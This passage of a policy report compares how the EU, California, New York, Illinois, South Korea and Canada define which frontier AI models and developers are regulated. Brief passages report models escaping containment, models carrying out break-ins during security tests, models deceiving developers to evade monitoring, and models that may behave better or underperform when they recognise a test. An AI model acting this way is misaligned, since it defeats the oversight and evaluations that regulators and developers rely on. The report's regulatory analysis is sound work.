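- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software
- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model may create. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed threats to fundamental rights alongside these four risks.

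The list makes the duty easier to carry out, but it also leads developers to focus on the risks it includes. Harmful manipulation is on the list, so every signatory has to consider the risk that its model could write invented quotations for ten million voters. The slow loss of French songs from a recommendation service is not, so a developer would have to identify that risk on its own and then decide that it was specific to the most advanced models, which it probably isn't.

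### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating a model itself to requiring the developer to act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that, after a series of incidents that summer, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

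The office has so far relied on the first power. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. A panel of independent experts helped write those questions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

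These cases may show whether the Act reaches a model during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes lawyers who think this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. In its 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout. The lawyers' argument looks strong for a model that no customer has used, but it is weaker for one already on sale, since testing that model does not happen "before" its release.

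### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California's legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave, if caused in certain ways, such as through a weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure.

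Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, preferred to base the threshold for regulation on "the system's actual risks" rather than a model's cost and computation. He argued that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes his warning that the public might gain a false sense of security, because the bill would not cover small specialised models.

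Newsom was in effect asking for a harm-based statute like the EU's high-risk rules. That approach suits a hiring tool, which is used in a setting that a regulator can examine. It suits SB 1047's risks badly, because the user, not the developer, decides to use a chatbot for weapons design. Newsom's point about small models is better, although covering more models would have been a more natural response to it than vetoing the bill.

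A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In between, he had convened a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Coverage under SB 53 still doesn't depend on where a model is used, so his main objection to SB 1047 applies to it too. The biggest change was to developers' duties. SB 1047 would have made them prevent harm, while SB 53 mainly makes them publish a safety plan, follow it and report what goes wrong. These lighter duties make a crude test of coverage easier to accept.

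### California's three definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Three definitions do most of the work:

- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other changes by its developer.
- A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.
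- A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

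The first two definitions set who has duties, without referring to harm, and the third sets what those duties are about. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan that describes how it tests for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does when it finds them.

This definition of harm is almost the reverse of AIDA's. Releasing a medical chatbot whose bad advice kills about ten users could have been a crime under AIDA, but in California the deaths are too few, come from separate incidents and fit none of the three routes. A weapon with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people fits California's definition much better. AIDA's criminal offence required harm to be "likely", while California requires only a "material" risk. California's statute doesn't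 define "material", so a developer could argue that the chance is too small to count, but the number of possible deaths would make that argument difficult.

The definition also covers attacks on companies, because it includes property regardless of who owns it. If a model breaks into a shipping company by itself and destroys $2 billion in data, that counts as a catastrophic risk. The same attack probably doesn't count if criminals closely direct the model, because of the rule about human oversight. This is an odd result, since a developer worried about customers' misuse would surely want to plan for both.

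The definition excludes election manipulation and biased hiring, however many people they affect. It also excludes much of the financial instability that worried Gillian Hadfield, because a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53 define the harms a company must plan for, but they don't limit the harm it may cause, and the company largely sets its own level of acceptable risk. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company whose model contributed to 51 deaths would not have broken SB 53 for that reason alone.

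The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. A loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Under this definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the break-ins its models carried out during security tests in 2026, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The EU's AI Office did ask about the break-ins, which it could do without anyone having been injured.

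### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than AIDA or the EU's Act. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so some duties can apply long before release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight.

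The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By default it must do this every three months, though it may specify another reasonable schedule, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 expanded compliance guide for frontier AI developers*. The law therefore covers a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only to help design the next one, whether or not that counts as using the model in trade.

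Outsiders see much less of this than of a release. A company must publish a transparency report, which covers matters such as a model's intended uses and risk assessment results, only when it "deploys" the model. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The internal summaries go to the state in confidence, so a journalist or a rival could not check whether they match what the company's employees believe.

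### One company under both laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $300 million, and far more than that from investors, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common approximation for the number of operations is six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25

The company first plans to stop there. It then decides to improve the model with reinforcement learning, which takes another 6.5 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

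| What happens | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The first training run passes 10^25 operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission | Not a frontier model |
| Further training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 | No change | A frontier model, but the company is not a large developer |
| The company releases the model | All the systemic-risk duties apply | It publishes a basic transparency report |
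| Revenue reaches $600 million in 2027 | No change | It is a large developer from 2028, so it needs a framework |
| It trains a more powerful successor in 2028 for internal use only | Disputed | The framework and the confidential summaries apply |

In the EU, the company has its main duties from the first training run, regardless of its revenue. It could still successfully claim that the model is too weak to pose a systemic risk, but it would have to prove this.

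California's SB 53 applies in stages. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million must describe its model when it releases it, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. But the law's section on penalties mentions only *large* frontier developers, so this company could apparently break those rules without being fined under it. If its revenue rose enough to make it a large developer, the penalties would apply even if its model were no more capable than before.

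The comparison is reversed for the successor, because California's rules on internal use clearly apply to it, while in Europe the company could rely on the exclusion for research before release. The Commission's position has support in one of the EU Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it. Under that recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even where the Act would exempt an ordinary model used only for internal processes. But a recital cannot override the definition, and no court has decided the point.

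Suppose another firm downloads the released model and adapts it for lawyers, using a small fraction of the original computation. The firm is not a frontier developer under California's law, which requires that a developer itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's computation.

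### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. The version that legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments copy California's main definitions almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that revenue replaced computation as the test of a large developer.

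The amendments also changed how many casualties make a catastrophe.

| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 | At least $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
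| EU AI Act | No number | No number |

New York halved its casualty threshold to match another state's, not in response to new evidence about the risks. The change probably makes little practical difference, because a developer guarding against a biological attack cannot estimate whether it would injure 60 people or 90, and would take much the same precautions either way.

The remaining differences from California are in enforcement. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of the amendments as introduced, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. A large developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and it must pay a share of supervision costs. Repeat violations carry penalties of up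 to $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules, including further reporting requirements. This is a much smaller delegation than AIDA's, because the statute already defines frontier models and catastrophic risk.

New York's final law does not require an independent audit, as MultiState points out in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. It addresses a weakness in the California model, where a company writes its own plan and is usually the only one that can tell whether it has followed it.

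### South Korea keeps a harm test

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to have a way to monitor and respond to accidents. The government's decree set the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

A Korean developer that passes this figure is covered only if its system also uses the most advanced AI technology and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. According to Korean press reports when the decree took effect in January 2026, officials did not think any existing model met all the conditions. The risk condition resembles the Act's test for high-impact AI, so even a developer well above 10^26 operations may have to argue about how much harm its system could do to establish whether the duties apply.

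## Do thresholds of compute, capability or company size avoid the problem?

Thresholds avoid part of the problem. A developer can count the operations in a training run without predicting who will use the model or whom it might hurt. But the count is only a proxy for danger, and legislators who choose a threshold still have to decide which dangers worry them. Someone also has to keep updating the threshold, because developers need less computation each year to build a model of a given ability.

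### The case for counting computation

A company plans the size of a training run before the run begins, so it can work out in advance whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained. A regulator can also check a claim about computation against records of chips, electricity and cloud rental, while a claim about "significant impact" is much more open to dispute.

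A high compute threshold protects small firms because reaching it costs so much. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the same reasoning to defend SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The committee said the bill's requirements were "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

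Cheaper chips weaken this protection. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, points out that more models could pass 10^26 as computing improves, so the law would cover developers the legislature did not have in mind. However, the opposite problem appeared first.

### Leading models below 10^26

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December 2026. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. He also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 operations,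 even if it did not limit the pace of its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Under California's SB 53, a model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model", so its developer has no duties for it. Anthropic probably remains covered, because one run above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought Kaplan's word "most" left room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If this outsider's guess is right, Anthropic has duties as a company but not for many of its products.

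A rival that matched those products but never trained a larger model would have no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue. Anthropic already publishes safety reports on its models, so for now the gap matters more for companies that would prefer not to publish them.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 operations, so it covers some models that California's threshold misses. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, for example, is below California's threshold but at eight times the EU's. Kaplan gave an upper limit and said that many models used considerably less, so his figures don't show how many Claude models, if any, fall below the EU's threshold too. The Commission could still designate a model below its threshold, but it would have to make the kind of judgment that the threshold was meant to replace.

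The answer also depends on what counts as training. Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN, which cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. California's count includes later changes to a model, so it matters whether a developer builds on an old model or starts again. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 4 × 10^25 to turn it into a successor. The successor's total is 1.1 × 10^26, so it is a frontier model. If the company instead trains the successor from scratch with 6 × 10^25 operations, the old model's operations don't count and the successor is exempt, even if it is more capable.

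The EU counts the computation used to make synthetic training data, but California's definition does not mention it. A company could therefore try to stay below California's 10^26 threshold by moving some computation from training to producing better data.

### What a sixfold gain does to a threshold

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using one sixth as many a year from now, and 10^26 ÷ 6^t after *t* years.

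| Time from now | Operations needed | Cost, if 10^26 costs $140 million |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| About 15 months | 10^25 | $14 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |

On these figures, in about 15 months a model as capable as today's 10^26 model would need too little training compute to trigger the EU's presumption. The costs assume constant chip prices, so cheaper chips would lower them further.

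The sixfold rate is rough. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. The table may therefore exaggerate how quickly a company with a small budget can catch up. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the figure after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25, still far below California's threshold.

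Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but whether they should depends on what they want to cover. If they are worried about a certain ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as developers need less computation to build that ability. If they want to cover only the few leading companies, it may have to rise as those companies train with more computation.

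Given the risks SB 53 addresses, its threshold should fall over time, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer when ten others can too. The legislature seems to have accepted this logic in the definition of catastrophic risk. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition excludes information already public in a similar form, unless the only other source is another general-purpose model. But a falling threshold would cover smaller companies every year, and sparing them was one of the main reasons for using computation as the measure.

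### Distillation, and computation after training

A developer can also save computation by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with a trillion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, the calculation is:

2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23

That is 2% of the EU's threshold and 0.2% of California's. The EU's rule on synthetic data barely raises the smaller model's total, even though the model it learned from may have taken hundreds of times as much computation to train. New York's legislators anticipated this, and the version of the RAISE Act they first passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million.

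None of these thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it runs. A customer can let the same model work on a problem for a minute or a week, or run a thousand copies together, and the computation used to train it stays the same. Jean-François Gagné warned Canadian MPs about this in 2023. A legal limit on this computation would be hard to write because the developer does not know in advance how much each customer will use. Regulators could at least require developers to test a model with as much computation as a determined customer might buy.

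### Measuring ability instead

Since computation is a stand-in for ability, legislators could try to measure ability itself. One possible measure between the two is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thought this was much better than computation alone because it captures gains in efficiency.

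Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. The figures below, from 机器之心, illustrate the problem by comparing the loss of OpenAI's older models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability, where higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
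| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a good score. A company that reached the limit might turn to more intensive reinforcement learning, which can magnify any mistake in the model's rewards.

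Kaplan's preferred package includes tests of the finished model. These measure something closer to what legislators care about, but at present developers mostly decide what to test for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies specify dangerous abilities in advance in their own safety frameworks. To test for help with a biological weapon, for example, a company might ask novices to attempt a simulated part of the process, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. If a law based coverage on such a test, the company would choose the novices, the task and the passing score unless a regulator took over those choices.

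Capability tests are also not yet reliable enough for laws to rely on them heavily. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

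Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four recent models, and its most capable, Fable 5.2, scored best. It also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it could have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. The audit measured conduct, not ability, but a model that recognised a test of weapons knowledge could likewise perform below its ability. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Designing a working cyberattack shows that a model has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester didn't draw it out.

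Outside testers help only as far as the company gives them access and lets them publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the testers see confidential material and state their main conclusions. It then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but a court deciding whether a model had passed a legal threshold would need to see the evidence.

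Capability tests therefore seem better suited to setting a covered company's duties than to deciding which companies are covered. SB 53 already uses them this way, but if its compute threshold misses a developer, nobody has to run the tests.

### Regulating the company

Another approach is to regulate the developer instead of sorting its models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They suggested deciding which companies to cover by measures such as spending on AI research and development. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a company runs its whole business, including its security and its use of models that it never sells. Regulators already supervise banks in a similar way, overseeing the bank as well as its individual loans.

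Kaplan's figures strengthen this argument. Each Claude model may need little computation by the standards of the law, but Anthropic as a whole uses a great deal. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On the assumptions above, one quarter's spending would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 operations, though much of the money goes on serving customers, experiments and synthetic data. A threshold based on total spending would cover Anthropic, and the company could not escape it by splitting its work into smaller runs.

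Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover a company that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, if at least one of its models cost $5 million or more, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure published by the California Attorney General, listed several signs of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI.

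These are probably better measures than revenue, which California uses. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. A revenue threshold is also easy to change in political negotiations. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million threshold to SB 53 to avoid burdening start-ups. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents.

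Any test of company size misses a small developer with a dangerous model. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download from January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported that the underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1 was not a catastrophe, but it showed that a developer could build a model this capable with a training run below both thresholds.

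Downloadable weights make company-size tests even weaker, because a small group can take a large company's model and remove its safeguards. The original developer may have complied with every rule, but the rules don't cover the group because it is too small. California's legislators knew that company-size tests have limits. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

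One way to find such developers is through the companies that rent them chips. SB 53 and New York's law put duties only on developers, but SB 1047 would also have put some on computing providers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A provider can see that an unknown customer has rented thousands of chips for a month, but it would be much less likely to notice a cheap distillation run.

### Who moves the number?

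Every threshold in these laws will need updating, so legislators must choose whether to keep the definition in the statute, where only a new law can change it, or let officials change it more quickly. Canada's Parliament was divided over the same choice for high-impact systems.

| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
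| California, SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by yearly regulation from 2027 |
| California ballot measure (proposed) | A new commission |
| South Korea | The government, by decree |

California has moved towards having legislators control which models and developers its AI laws cover. SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model every year, according to LegiPlex's summary, though only legislators could have changed the $100 million cost test. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in response to objections and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations, starting by 1 January 2027.

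Even if the department recommended a lower threshold on that date and the legislature agreed at once, an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, developers would by then need only one thirty-sixth of the computation to match a model that had just met the threshold when SB 53 took effect.

The EU can move faster, because the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, as it can the list of high-risk uses. That doesn't guarantee it will act quickly, and so far it has left the threshold at 10^25. It must keep the threshold in line with the "state of the art", but that could justify either raising it as the leading companies use more compute or lowering it as training becomes more efficient.

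Delegation is less troubling here than it was in AIDA, because the Commission can change a number within a class that legislators have described, while Canada's cabinet would have decided whether whole areas of life belonged on the list. The difference is smaller when officials define capability. A new commission would set the capability threshold under the California ballot measure, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). A company reading the measure would know roughly how large it had to be to be covered, but not how capable its models had to be. Canadian companies were in a similar position when they read AIDA in 2022.

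According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for large developers should fall to 10^25. At the sixfold rate, this tenfold cut would make up for about 15 months of progress, so legislators would soon have to cut it again. California now has to revisit other choices besides the threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve other contributors (2026), treats which companies the law should cover as a design choice that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

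Governor Newsom's administration went further on 18 November 2026, recommending baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield helped advise on the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a power to limit AI's role in designing its own successors. Standards for all AI companies would cover those whose models fall below the 10^26 compute threshold. But the state would have to define an AI company and decide which standards make sense for both Anthropic and a maker of restaurant software.

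### Duties during development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

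These duties would apply when the risks from unreleased models arise, whereas those in AIDA's amended text mostly would not have. Some of this work has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

The waiting period also needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide when a model is "much stronger". Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had scored 4.7 points above Fable 5. A law could start the wait at a gain of five or ten points, but the company designs the index and runs the tests. Computation would be easier to audit, but it would be a poor measure of progress that doesn't come from larger training runs.

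*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computation that goes to research on more capable models, and suggests a cap of 15%. An independent auditor would check how the company divides all its computation between that research, safety work and serving customers, so there would be no need to judge each model. Auditors can measure these shares, and the cap would still work if individual training runs shrank. But the company would have an incentive to label capability research as something else, and much research on making models reliable also makes them more capable.

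David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies that use regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules whose costs they can afford and smaller rivals can't. The suspicion is reasonable, because resident evaluators and outside tests are expensive and a threshold of 10^25 would bring more of Anthropic's competitors under the law. But that threshold would also cover Anthropic's own models below 10^26, and a waiting period most disadvantages the company with the strongest unreleased model.

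Anthropic's motives matter less than how legislators write the exemption. If they exempt companies that spend less than, say, $500 million a year on AI, small rivals bear almost none of the cost and Sacks's objection is much weaker. But by the efficiency figures above, in two years it would cost about $4 million to match a model that costs $140 million to train today, and exempt companies could afford that.

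## What did Canada propose after the bill died, and does it reach frontier models?

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced two narrower bills, C-34 on online safety and C-36 on privacy, but it has not introduced another general AI law. Neither bill would impose special duties on developers of unusually capable models, though C-34 would regulate some chatbots that frontier developers sell.

AIDA lapsed with the rest of C-27 in January 2025, according to Parliament's record, though some web pages in 2026 still described it as moving through Parliament. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* confirms that the new privacy bill has no equivalent to AIDA. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the government would put less weight on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The two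 bills are closer to Park's preferred approach of separate rules for separate uses.

### Which chatbots Bill C-34 covers

House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the text as introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Act with duties for social media, chatbots and some other online services. A "chatbot service" is an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet
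- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app
- it gives adaptive, human-like answers in a conversation
- a user could use it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship or therapy
- its developer or operator has not fully determined its answers in advance

The bill does not seem to define "artificial intelligence system", as the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) points out. This matters less than it did in AIDA, because the other conditions already exclude most software. The fourth condition is the least certain, because it depends on what a chatbot is capable of, not on what its maker intends, and people can befriend almost any general chatbot. A bank's customer service bot might meet it too if the bank built the bot on a general-purpose model with few restrictions. Regulations could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes,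 which might settle whether the bill covers the bank's bot.

The bill's duties apply to a chatbot that meets all five conditions only if it has a "significant number of users", a threshold cabinet would set by regulation. Cabinet could also designate a smaller chatbot if satisfied that it posed "a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada". The bill defines neither "harm" nor "significant" for this purpose, so small companies would face the same difficulty that AIDA posed.

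| Product | Would C-34's chatbot duties apply? |
|---|---|
| General chatbot with millions of Canadian users | Almost certainly, once cabinet sets the number |
| Companion app with 20,000 users | Depends on the number, or on designation |
| Chatbot tutor used in schools | The same, unless regulations exempt tutoring |
| Résumé screener | No, because it does not hold conversations |
| Frontier model that only its developer uses | No, because the public cannot reach it |
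| Model weights published for download | Probably not, but a popular chatbot built on them could qualify |

The duties would fall on whoever operates the chatbot. OpenAI would have them because it operates ChatGPT. But if a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model, the start-up would have the duties, even though the model's developer may be the only one able to change how the model behaves.

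### The duty to act responsibly

An operator would have to take "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds of such content: sexual images of someone who has not consented (including realistic fakes), sexual material that victimises children, material that could lead a child to self-harm, bullying of children, hate speech, incitement to violence, and material that promotes or assists terrorism or violent extremism.

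The operator must also reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human, pose as a licensed professional such as a doctor, manipulate users into an emotional attachment that may isolate them, or encourage suicide, self-harm or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available.

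These lists replace AIDA's general definition of harm, under which a company would have had to decide whether a ten-dollar loss was a harm. The lists are much easier to apply. For example, a company can write a thousand test messages in which a user mentions suicide and count how often its chatbot offers a crisis line.

"Adequate" is still a matter of degree. For social media, the bill requires the regulator to consider how well the measures work, the size of the service, the operator's resources and whether the measures discriminate. It also specifies that operators need not unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot sections include neither these factors nor the protection for expression. An operator facing a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, may therefore have its chatbot interrupt a novelist writing a murder scene.

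Arguments about how to define harm have continued, but over narrower phrases. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the Conservatives want to replace the bill's test for hatred, "detestation or vilification", with a tougher one from criminal law. The Supreme Court used similar words to the bill's in 2013 when it interpreted a provincial ban on hate speech, so operators could at least consult case law, which didn't exist for AIDA's term "high-impact".

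### Weapons, cyberattacks and elections

C-34 deals with one catastrophic risk, AI-assisted terrorism, more directly than AIDA's list of uses did. Its definition of terrorism content includes providing "training, skills or expertise" so that someone may commit an act of terrorism. The operator of a large chatbot would therefore have to reduce the risk that the chatbot teaches a terrorist to make a biological weapon, whether or not the operator intended that use.

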